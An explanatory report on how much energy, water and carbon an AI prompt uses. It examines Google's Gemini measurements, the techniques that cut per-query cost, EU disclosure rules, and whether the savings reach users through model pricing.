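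Elsworth and colleagues compared published results for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The model used about 1.7 Wh per prompt in the AI Energy Score test, six times the figure of about 0.28 Wh under ML.ENERGY's conditions.

Batching explains much of the sixfold gap between the two projects. A chip with a full batch draws more power than one serving a single user, but its output increases by much more. The projects also used different prompts and software, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of batching alone.

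The gap has since widened. According to Oviedo and colleagues, version 3.0 of the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured a median of 0.04 Wh for the same Llama model, about a fortieth of the AI Energy Score result. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) says that version 3.0 brought newer software and a rewritten test program. The model's parameters did not change, so the drop from 0.28 to 0.04 Wh shows how much per-query figures depend on the serving system.

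Oviedo and colleagues conclude that tests that run queries one at a time, without batching, overstate the energy use of large commercial services by a factor of 4 to 20. They work for a company that sells such services, but their engineering argument is sound, and Hugging Face, one of the groups behind the AI Energy Score, accepts part of it. In a post on OpenAI's open-weight models, Hugging Face says that batching and quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, would improve on the measured efficiency. One-at-a-time tests are still useful for ranking models under identical conditions, and they give a more accurate estimate for someone who runs a model on a private computer.

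Estimates of how much extra energy reasoning uses depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2025) reported in December that models with reasoning used 30 times more power on average than those without it, across 1,000 prompts in the AI Energy Score tests. Yang and Armour switched reasoning on and off in the same models, with full batches, and found an average increase of about 3.7 times.

Both results can be right. Yang and Armour used examination-style problems, which produce long answers even with reasoning off. Reasoning can lengthen the answers to easy questions by a much larger factor. Yang and Armour also capped the length of every answer, which cut off 17 per cent of those written with reasoning on and lowered the energy measured for the most verbose models.

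The same study found that later tokens in a very long answer used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as early ones. The chip must keep more of the conversation in memory as the answer grows, so it can serve fewer users at once. Estimates that multiply a fixed energy per token by the answer's length will therefore be too low for long reasoning. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimate of 3.91 Wh has this problem.

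In ML.ENERGY's latest results, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used a median of 7.45 Wh per problem on Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Its answers averaged 11,287 tokens, a length that is unusual in a chatbot.

None of these benchmarks can test Gemini or ChatGPT. The University of Michigan (2026) acknowledges that the ML.ENERGY software cannot measure proprietary models in private data centres. A company could, however, run the software on its own machines. Elsworth and colleagues suggest that open-weight models are probably less efficient than the best commercial ones. That would help explain why Google's figure is lower than many benchmark results, but only Google has the data to check this explanation.

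### Water, carbon and missing totals

In Google's paper, only the energy figure comes from meters. The company calculates water and carbon by multiplying that energy by averages for its data centres, as Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*. Most public criticism has been about those two conversions.

Google estimates water use by multiplying the energy of the computing equipment by 1.15 litres per kWh, the average amount its data centres evaporate for cooling. The result is 0.26 millilitres per prompt, or about five drops. Google did not count the water that power stations consume. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, told The Verge that the company was "just hiding the critical information", PC Gamer reported.

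An earlier study by Ren and colleagues estimated that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, used 10 to 50 millilitres of water per response, including water used at power stations. Google compared its own on-site figure with the highest total in that study, which Ren called misleading, according to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*. The objection is fair, because Google's figure excludes water used at power stations.

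The missing water is easy to estimate. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, a reply to the critics, cites a figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory of 4.52 litres per kWh for the power stations that supply American data centres. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, that adds 1.1 millilitres:

0.26 + (0.24 × 4.52) ≈ 1.3 millilitres

Google's published number is thus about a fifth of the total water use, if its electricity is typical of American data centres. The critics are right that Google left out most of the water, but the total is still only about 27 drops per prompt, well below the bottom of Ren's range for GPT-3. Mukherjee (2026) repeated the criticism in November 2026 in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

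Google's rule was to count only what it controls, which excludes power stations because it does not run them. It followed this rule for water, leaving out what power stations use, but still counted the carbon they emit.

Google calculates its carbon figure using market-based accounting, a method in the international greenhouse-gas standard that credits a company for the clean electricity it buys, even if its data centres draw power from a grid that burns coal and gas. The alternative, location-based accounting, uses the average emissions of the local grid. Google's average emissions for 2024 were 94 grams per kWh under the market-based method and 345 under the location-based method.

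With the market-based factor, the electricity for a median prompt accounts for 0.023 grams of emissions. Google adds 0.010 grams, mainly for making the hardware, and rounds the sum to 0.03. With the location-based factor, the sum would be 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much. Supporters of the market-based method argue that it rewards companies that pay for new wind and solar farms. Critics reply that these payments may not change what local power stations burn when a data centre needs electricity.

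The choice between market-based and location-based emission factors has less effect on the reported fall in emissions. Google reported a 44-fold reduction per prompt, which combines a 47-fold fall in electricity emissions with a 36-fold fall in hardware emissions. Electricity emissions fell 47-fold because energy per prompt fell 33-fold and the market-based factor fell from 135 to 94 grams per kWh. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 grams, and using it would have made the combined reduction about 35-fold. Most of the 44-fold fall therefore depends on the energy figure and is subject to the uncertainty about its median.

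For estimating AI's electricity demand, the missing mean and the missing number of prompts are more serious problems than either conversion, because nobody can work out the total without them. Joshi argues in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* that companies which used to disclose nothing can now choose the numbers that suit them and still win praise for openness. Google defends the median as describing a typical user, but that does not explain why it could not have published the mean as well.

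Vahdat and Dean say that Google released the method so that the industry would measure AI's resource use more consistently. In footnotes to their summary, they describe the figure as a point-in-time analysis, warn that it may change as models and users' behaviour change, and state that no independent third party has verified the data or the claims. Outside estimates offer some support for the 0.24 Wh figure, but not for the 7.9 Wh implied for May 2024, because nobody outside the company measured Gemini then and Google gave no breakdown of it like the one for 2025.

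The measurement is also getting old. According to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, Google's latest environmental report repeats the 33-fold and 44-fold falls. Both figures still cover the year to May 2025, and Google has since replaced the models behind the Gemini app.

### What companies have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure, but not the kind that would settle these questions. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to record each model's energy consumption in their technical documentation. A provider that does not know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

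The documentation goes to regulators, not the public, and the Act sets no standard way to measure or compare energy use, according to the Green Software Foundation, an industry group. The duty also applies to models, but a search answer may involve several models, a web index and many ordinary servers. Google could fully comply with the duty without disclosing to anyone how much energy an AI Overview uses.

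A dispute over the Act's code of practice has made even this duty uncertain. The code, a set of guidelines to help providers comply with the law, includes a form for documenting energy use. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's Ombudswoman that the code exempts providers who lack energy data. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, reports that Lagodinsky believes this exemption contradicts the law's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable.

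Lagodinsky had first taken the matter to the European Commission, which said it could decide only whether the code as a whole was adequate. After the complaint, the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked for a meeting by 20 March 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

In April 2026 the European Commission began asking AI developers how to measure energy use in both training and operation. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the Commission will also use the answers to help design a possible energy label for AI. To create a label, the Commission would have to settle the choices that differ among current figures: the measurement boundary, batch size, answer length, and whether to report a median or a mean. But it currently has no legal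 basis under the AI Act to introduce one, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

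## What made each query cheaper?

Changes to the models account for most of the fall in energy per Gemini prompt. Elsworth and colleagues break down the 33-fold reduction between May 2024 and May 2025 into a 23-fold reduction from model improvements and a 1.4-fold reduction from better use of machines. These multiply to about 32, which matches 33 within rounding. Model improvements alone would have cut the median prompt's energy use from an implied 7.9 Wh to about 0.34 Wh, and better use of machines alone would have cut it to about 5.7 Wh.

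The breakdown doesn't list new chips separately, so any gain from them was either small or included in one of the two factors. The saving seems to have come from using less machine time. Emissions from making the hardware fell 36-fold per prompt, which the paper attributes to fewer machine-hours. If a machine-hour carried the same emissions in both years, the median prompt needed a thirty-sixth of the machine time, on machines that drew about 9 per cent more power. Hardware is most of the cost, so the cost of the median prompt probably fell steeply too.

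The paper lists techniques that Google expects contributed to the 23-fold reduction from "model improvements", but it does not divide the reduction among them. One of them, the Transformer architecture, dates from 2017 and underlies every Gemini model, so it cannot explain a fall that began in 2024. Outside researchers have measured the savings from most of the other techniques on open-weight models.

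### Batching

Batching affects how much several of the other techniques save. Suppose that a server spends 100 joules on every decoding step to load the model's parameters and keep the chips powered, plus 1 joule for each user in the batch. (A joule is one watt for one second, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour.) Each step gives every user one token, so with *B* users

**energy per token = 100 ÷ B + 1 joules**

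| Users in the batch | Energy per token | Energy per 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 J | 14 Wh |
| 10 | 11 J | 1.5 Wh |
| 50 | 3 J | 0.42 Wh |
| 100 | 2 J | 0.28 Wh |
| 400 | 1.25 J | 0.17 Wh |

If the number of users falls from 100 to 10 at night, each answer takes 5.5 times as much energy, although the model and the questions are the same. Spreading users across more servers than they need also raises the energy per answer. Two servers with 50 users each use 3 joules per token. Moving all 100 users to one server and using the other for a different model cuts that to 2 joules. This 1.5-fold saving is close to the 1.4-fold gain that Google reports. Elsworth and colleagues write that Google moves models between machines in near-real time as demand changes.

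These numbers are invented, but measurements show the same pattern. *Where Do the Joules Go?* found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five on Nvidia chips. The paper explains that a GPU draws some power even when little of it is working, and a fuller batch spreads that power over more tokens. The saving levels off once the chip is busy. One 30-billion-parameter coding model neared that point at about 512 simultaneous requests, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1's energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

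Padding short prompts to the length of the longest one in a batch can offset part of the saving from batching. In tests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) found that energy per output token fell rapidly as batches grew, but the energy for reading each useful input token rose because of padding. Commercial software mostly avoids this waste through continuous batching, which *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes as adding and removing requests between decoding steps.

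Users wait longer for each token when a chip processes requests in large batches. Memory also limits batch size. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, one H100 chip running OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model could handle only 64 requests at a time. Adding a second chip raised the limit to 2,048 and lowered the minimum energy by 68 per cent.

A popular search engine can fill its batches more easily than a small competitor can. Growth in AI search traffic alone therefore lowers the energy per query, until batches reach the limit set by memory or by how long users will wait.

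### Smaller models and fewer active parameters

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. The student usually trains on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the correct token alone. Google makes its Flash and Flash-Lite models this way. A student with a tenth of the teacher's parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token. According to Elsworth and colleagues, a smaller model also lets Google use larger batches without making users wait longer.

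The student model is usually weaker on hard questions, and the company has to train and run the teacher first. The company can then send easy questions to the student and keep the large model for hard ones, which lowers the average energy per prompt even if neither model changes. The model that sorts the prompts also uses some energy and makes mistakes. A user who gets a poor answer may ask again, which offsets part of the saving.

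A service can use the same sorting to decide whether a model reasons at length before it answers. *Where Do the Joules Go?* tested Qwen 3 32B, an Alibaba model that can answer with or without such reasoning. The model used 95 joules (0.03 Wh) for an ordinary conversational reply with reasoning off and 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh) for a science problem with reasoning on. The second answer was eleven times as long, and each token took twice as much energy because long answers force the server to use smaller batches. This 23-fold difference overstates what a service would save by switching reasoning off, because the tasks were different. Yang and Armour's 3.7-fold difference, on identical problems, is a better guide for hard questions.

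Mixture of experts reduces the work inside a single model. Most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and the model uses only a few of these blocks for each token. Elsworth and colleagues say this can reduce computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100.

Measured energy savings are smaller than the reduction in active parameters would suggest. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token, used 3.56 times less energy per token than a conventional model with 32 billion, despite having about a tenth as many active parameters. One reason for the gap is that different users' tokens need different experts, so a chip processing a full batch still has to load nearly all of them. The whole model also has to fit in memory. A version with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, needed more GPUs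 and used more energy than the conventional model.

The energy saved by mixture of experts also depends on traffic. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) measured a small Qwen mixture-of-experts model at 10.3 joules per token when it handled one request at a time, partly because choosing experts and sending tokens to them adds work. When requests were batched, the model used 3.8 joules per token, half the 7.6 joules of a conventional 8-billion-parameter model.

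### Making each token cheaper

Quantization typically stores each of a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, so the chip moves half as much data for each one. Recent chips also do 8-bit arithmetic faster. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that, under the heaviest load, using 8-bit numbers cut the energy for a batch of requests to Llama 3 405B, a very large Meta model, by 29 per cent, from about 45 to 32 kilojoules. The testers noticed no loss of accuracy on their prompts.

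Under light load, quantization can increase energy use, because the chip has to convert numbers between formats and the extra work outweighs the saving. *Where Do the Joules Go?* compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models:

| Requests in the batch | Comparisons in which 8-bit used less energy | Median change in energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
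| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

*Position* reports a much larger saving of about 66 per cent, but calls its comparison illustrative because the conditions differed in more than the number format.

Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft the next few tokens. The large model checks them all in one pass, keeps those it accepts and adds one of its own. In the standard version of the method, the text is as good as what the large model would produce alone.

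Suppose the invented server also runs a small model that drafts four tokens at a time and uses negligible energy. The large model now processes five tokens per user in each step. With one user, a step uses 105 joules. If the large model accepts three of the four drafted tokens, the step produces four tokens at about 26 joules each, instead of 101 without speculation. With 100 users and the same acceptance rate, a step uses 600 joules and produces 400 tokens at 1.5 joules each, only a quarter less than the 2 joules without speculation. If the large model accepts just one drafted token per user, the step produces 200 tokens at 3 joules each, which is worse than not speculating.

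*Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) found this pattern on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, with batches of up to 64 requests. Checking used more energy than drafting, the saving shrank as batches grew, and some drafting methods wasted energy at large batch sizes. Google values the technique partly because it needs fewer accelerators, but *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) points out that a faster answer does not guarantee an equal energy saving. The saving also depends on the model family and the size difference between the two models. Researchers are still improving the method. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* cites a version that accepts several drafted tokens jointly and uses 23.6 per cent less energy than the standard one.

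Storing intermediate results saves more than any of these. For each token it reads or writes, the model calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. Without stored copies, it would have to start again from the beginning for each new token, so reading 1,000 tokens and writing 500 would mean processing about 625,000 in total. With a key-value cache, it processes about 1,500. Nearly every service already had one by 2024, so the basic technique probably explains little of Google's 33-fold fall.

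The cache takes up memory that could otherwise hold more requests, so compressing it allows larger batches. In *Position*'s illustrative comparison, one compression method cut energy per token by about 54 per cent and roughly tripled the batch size. A search engine could also store finished answers to common questions and reuse them at almost no cost. Elsworth and colleagues do not mention storing answers for Gemini, where conversations are more varied than search queries.

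Scheduling brings smaller gains. Google runs prefill and decode on separate accelerators and tunes each set for its task. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* cites a method for mixture-of-experts models called layered prefill, which processes a long prompt a few layers at a time so that the chip loads each expert less often. The method lowered energy per token by up to 22 per cent.

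### Shortening the prompt

Prompt compression deletes the words that a small model scores as least informative, so the main model has less text to process. In *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, Johnson (2026) tested it on coding, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The detailed comparison covers 16,270 calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat.

| Share of the prompt kept | Tests passed | Energy, DeepSeek-Chat | Energy, GPT-4o-mini |
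|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | baseline | baseline |
| 70% | 1.5% | +257% | +2.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | +753% | −26% |
| 30% | 0.2% | +2,140% | +22% |

DeepSeek-Chat used more energy because its average answer grew from 21 tokens to 798 when the prompt was cut by 70 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's answers stayed between 20 and 39 tokens. Johnson concludes that the effect of compression depends on the provider, but the test used only one model from each of two companies, so the difference could come from the models rather than the providers.

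Johnson had no access to either company's machines and estimated the energy with a formula based on token counts, model size and assumptions about each provider. On models Johnson could run locally, the formula was off by about 35 per cent on average. That error is too small to reverse the result for DeepSeek-Chat, which comes from a 38-fold increase in answer length.

The study also reports that DeepSeek-Chat used 17 times as much energy as GPT-4o-mini before compression, and recommends choosing an efficient model over shortening prompts. The 17-fold gap is much weaker evidence because both models wrote about 20 tokens per answer, so most of the gap must come from the model sizes and provider adjustments that Johnson put into the formula.

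The fall in accuracy is a bigger problem than the energy use. A method that makes nearly every answer wrong is useless even when it saves 26 per cent, and a company would presumably notice before releasing it. For AI search, the practical risk is trimming the retrieved web pages too much. Reading a few short passages already uses little energy, so a small increase in answer length could cancel the saving.

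### Newer chips

Chips improve more slowly than models do, but they have improved with each recent generation.

| New chip | Compared with | Reported gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood (2025) | Trillium (2024) | 2 times the performance per watt | Google's specification |
| Google TPU 8t and 8i (2026) | Ironwood | Up to 2 times the performance per watt | Google's specification |
| Nvidia B200 | H100 | 35% less energy per token (median) | Outside measurements |
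| Google "Frozen v2" (2028 at the earliest) | Google's latest chips | 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power | Press report |

Google's *Ironwood* (2025) compares the efficiency of chip generations by peak arithmetic per watt of rated power. This measure is a poor guide to the energy used to generate an answer, because the chip spends much of its time during decode waiting for data from memory. Ironwood's memory delivers data 4.5 times as fast as Trillium's, which may matter more for decode than its peak arithmetic. Google announced the chip in April 2025 for release later that year, so it cannot have contributed much to the 33-fold fall.

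The Nvidia comparison is more informative because it comes from running real models. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, B200 chips used less energy than H100s in 63 of 72 comparisons at equal response speed, with results ranging from 82 per cent less to 53 per cent more. The B200 sometimes used more energy when users needed very fast replies, because several H100s working in parallel could handle a larger batch within the time limit.

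Vahdat claims in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the TPU 8i delivers 80 per cent better performance per dollar. That would cut the cost of a given amount of work by 44 per cent, compared with a reduction of up to half in its energy use. SemiAnalysis found that TPUs did not outperform Nvidia's GPUs across most of its tests, but their lower hourly cost made up for their lower output over much of the range.

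A new chip takes years to change a fleet's average efficiency, and Google's figures for its fleet differ. In April 2026 Vahdat wrote that Google's data centres delivered six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, while Corio's figure in November was three times. The figures may cover different years or define computing differently. Google is adding chips faster than before. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counts four new TPU systems in a single year.

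The largest promised gain would come from a chip that does not exist yet. In July 2026, Reuters' *Google plans new chip to run Gemini models more efficiently* relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Google was designing a server chip with parts of Gemini built into the hardware. An ordinary accelerator can run any model but has to load the model's parameters from memory. Adrien (2026) explains in *Google préparerait une puce IA ultra-efficace pour Gemini* that building part of the model into the chip would avoid some of that data movement and some of the computation.

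Engineers had not yet decided how much of the model to hardwire, so the estimate of 6 to 10 times is a design goal at best. Google did not confirm the project. A spokesperson told Reuters only that its teams constantly research new ideas and design hardware and software together. Google can load a new model onto a TPU the day it is ready, but a hardwired chip could become outdated whenever Gemini changes. Hardwiring more of the model would save more energy, but Google might have to replace the chip sooner.

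### Gains that continue and gains that run out

In the outside studies, mixture of experts saved a factor of 3.56, batching about 4 and quantization 1.4. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 20-fold, close to Google's 23-fold, if Google started from a conventional 16-bit model on poorly filled chips. A company of its size is unlikely to have served most of its prompts that way in May 2024. If Gemini already used some of these techniques, a large part of Google's reduction probably came from answering the median prompt with a smaller model.

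Moving traffic to a smaller model saves energy only once. If the smaller model uses a tenth of the energy, the average energy per query falls by up to 90% as prompts move over, and then stops falling. Making the default model larger again would reverse the saving.

Better use of machines has a limit too. Eliminating idle machines and building overhead would have saved less than a fifth of the energy of a median Gemini prompt in May 2025. Fuller batches could save more, but only until the chips are fully busy or the answers become too slow. Quantization can go from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, but few steps remain after that, and each one makes it harder to keep the answers accurate.

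New chips and better small models can bring gains repeatedly. If each TPU generation doubles performance per watt and a new one arrives about every year, three generations bring an eightfold gain in about three years, though the fleet as a whole will lag behind. Distillation can also keep bringing gains as long as teacher models improve, because a better teacher can train a student model of the same size to answer questions that used to need a larger one.

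Neither source of gains is likely to sustain a 33-fold fall every year. At that rate, the median prompt's energy use would fall from 0.24 Wh in May 2025 to 0.0002 Wh (0.8 joules) in May 2027. Qwen 3 32B, at its most efficient on a B200 chip, would use that much energy to write five tokens.

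## Do users and customers get the savings?

A company that can produce an answer more cheaply doesn't have to charge less for it. Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers. If an answer costs 2 cents less to produce and its price falls by 1 cent, pass-through is 50 per cent. A saving can also reach users as more service for the same price, which is the main way it can reach people who use Google Search for free.

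### What determines pass-through

When many companies sell the same service and can all serve more customers at the same unit cost, the price stays close to that cost. A company that keeps a saving loses customers to one that cuts its price, so nearly all of the saving reaches buyers. This applies only to savings that every seller can make, such as those from quantization. If only one company has a cheaper chip, it can price just below its rivals and keep the rest of the saving.

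A company without competitors passes on less. Suppose that customers buy fewer answers as the price rises, in a straight line, and stop buying at 10 cents. With a price of *p* cents and a cost of *c* cents, the company's profit is proportional to

(p − c) × (10 − p)

which is highest at

**p = (10 + c) ÷ 2**

When the cost falls from 4 cents to 2 cents, the most profitable price falls from 7 cents to 6, so buyers get half of the saving. In a standard model of a market with a few identical sellers, each of which decides how much to sell, pass-through (the share of the saving that buyers get) is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) for *n* sellers. That is 67 per cent with two sellers and 80 per cent with four.

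The result that a monopolist passes on half of its savings depends on demand being a straight line. Suppose instead that every 1 per cent cut in price raises sales by about 2 per cent, at any price. A monopolist then makes the most profit by charging twice its cost. If the cost of an answer falls from 4 cents to 2, the price falls from 8 cents to 4, a cut of twice what the company saved.

Capacity also matters, because a company with no spare chips gains little by lowering its price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent research, reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. If a data centre can produce 100 million answers a day and sells them all at 1 cent each, cheaper electricity gives the company no more answers to sell and no reason to charge less. If engineers halve the chip time per answer, the same data centre can produce 200 million a day, and the company may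 have to cut the price to sell them all. Google's energy reduction came mostly from using less machine time, which is more likely to lower prices when chips are scarce.

### The price of a fixed capability

Developers and businesses pay for models by the token, at published prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47 per cent a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year is about 8 per cent of what it was (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08), a 13-fold fall.

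The study used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each one, it set a target score and compared the lowest cost of reaching it at different dates over three years. In the main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three related OpenAI models, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

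Roodman and Bye put that fall at 725-fold. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, by 66 per cent a quarter, and slow to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. One possible reason, Roodman and Bye suggest, is that a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

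If they are right, part of the 13-fold fall in price comes from a shrinking markup, and the cost of serving has fallen less. Open-weight models offer a rough check, because any company with enough chips can serve them and competition should keep their prices close to cost. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that the prices of open-licence models fell significantly more slowly than prices across all models. The paper also notes that makers of closed models tend not to change the price of an older model. Their customers usually have to switch models to get the saving.

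Other estimates of the yearly fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold fall for a given benchmark level. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. All of these estimates show a fall, which matters more than the exact figure of 13.

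The 13-fold fall in price is not directly comparable with the 4.5-fold fall in Google's cost of serving Gemini over 2025, so it doesn't show that customers received more than the whole saving. Roodman and Bye measure the price of a fixed level of performance, while Google's cost is an average over models that it keeps replacing with better ones. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) also points out that Epoch AI did not measure an average price. A customer who always buys the newest model may see no fall in price.

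### The newest model and the finished task

OpenAI's releases in September 2026 show how much the trend depends on what a customer buys. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models the same tasks and reports each model's average cost per task and overall score. The table combines the firm's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Astra is OpenAI's most capable line, and Sol is a cheaper one for everyday work.

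| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task | Score compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1.99 | 6 points lower |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.05 | 5 points lower |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.72 | 1 point lower |

A customer who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra paid 2.5 times as much per token, but the cost of a task rose by only 64 per cent because Astra used fewer tokens. A customer who moved to GPT-6 Sol instead got a slightly better score for 47 per cent less.

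GPT-6.1 Sol then cut the cost of a task by another 31 per cent at the same list prices, although it produced 10 to 30 per cent more output than GPT-6 Sol. The saving probably came partly from a bigger discount on cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse. OpenAI raised that discount from 90 to 95 per cent, which halved the price.

In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis had published its results for Astra only ten weeks earlier. Token prices alone can explain the difference. Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra for ordinary tokens and a tenth as much for cached input, so the same tokens would cost between 10 and 20 per cent as much.

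OpenAI had not changed Sol's prices since September, so existing Sol customers got a better model for the same price. The 85 per cent saving went to customers who had been paying for GPT-6 Astra and could do the same work with Sol. Those who needed OpenAI's best model could move to GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra but twice what GPT-5.6 Sol cost in September.

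Dollar costs per task can be compared only within one version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page later listed $6.24 per task for the model that had cost $3.26 in September, although token prices were the same. The model's score also rose, from 53 to 57, presumably because the tasks or the scoring had changed. Fifteen per cent of $6.24 is about 94 cents, but that figure can't be compared with GPT-6.1 Sol's 72 cents.

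A lower token price may also not reduce the bill if the model writes more. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Opus 4.6 used twice as many output tokens as its predecessor in Artificial Analysis's tests. Anthropic would have had to halve the price per output token to keep the cost of the output the same.

Competition between the large laboratories has not brought their prices together. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, at about a third of the cost. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score, but a task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable. Anthropic could not have kept charging more than twice as much if customers treated the two as interchangeable. Some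 customers may value qualities that the scores don't measure, and changing the model behind a working product takes time, so a seller can keep part of a saving.

Monthly subscribers don't pay by the token, so they benefit through their usage limits. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, so users can do more within their limits. If OpenAI keeps the limits the same, subscribers get the savings without a change in price.

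### The fee for a web search

Developers who build an AI search service also pay a fee for each web search the model makes. *Look It Up* put this fee at one cent in 2025. Cheaper language models don't by themselves reduce the cost of crawling and indexing the web.

Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol makes one search, reads 10,000 tokens of web pages and writes a 500-token answer. If the developer pays the normal rate for all the tokens, reading costs 2 cents and writing 0.5 cents. A one-cent search fee brings the total to 3.5 cents. If token prices fell tenfold and the search fee stayed the same, the tokens would cost 0.25 cents and the whole answer 1.25 cents, so the developer's bill would fall by less than a factor of three.

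The percentage saving shrinks further when a question takes more searches. With five searches and the same amount of text, the answer would cost 7.5 cents before the fall in token prices and 5.25 cents after it, a saving of 30 per cent. Google's AI Mode also runs multiple searches per question (query fan-out), but Google owns its index and pays no search fee.

### Free search

Google Search was already free, but lower costs can still benefit its users if Google gives AI answers to more queries, uses better models, responds faster or offers the service in more places.

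Cost once limited how many queries could get an AI answer. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that an AI answer would cost 0.36 cents, or 22 per cent of the 1.61 cents that a search brought in. At 0.03 cents, the upper end of the rough cost range for a Gemini prompt, an answer would use 2 per cent of that revenue, so Google can afford to give one even when the query brings in very little.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* says that AI Mode queries doubled in the third quarter of 2025, when the feature had 75 million daily users. By July 2026, Pichai was describing AI Overviews and AI Mode as one continuous search experience. Lower costs made this expansion affordable, but Google also had to keep its users from leaving for ChatGPT, and might have expanded the service even if costs had not fallen.

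A developer's saving appears on an invoice, but nobody can calculate what percentage of the savings reaches users through these benefits, because a better search answer has no price. Some users would prefer a page of links, so they don't gain from a wider rollout of AI answers.

Free search also takes users' attention by showing them ads. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, announced in October 2026 that ads in AI Mode would expand to more countries, and that American users would see them over several turns of a conversation. If Google showed users few ads while the service was new, adding more would take away some of that benefit, even though the service would still be free.

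Advertisers are the paying customers of search, and the prices they pay have risen. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that they paid 4 per cent more per click than a year earlier, while the number of paid clicks grew by 8 per cent. Google sells these clicks by auction, so the price depends mainly on what a new customer is worth to competing advertisers, and cheaper AI answers do not lower their bids.

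### Lower income from AI Mode

A lower cost per answer raises Google's profit only if income per answer doesn't fall by as much. On the October 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked why faster growth in queries had not brought faster growth in search revenue. Schindler replied that AI Mode queries were growing strongly but had "lower monetization", meaning that each one earned less than a traditional search. *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* (Ehsan, 2026) suggests that a long conversational answer may leave less room for paid links.

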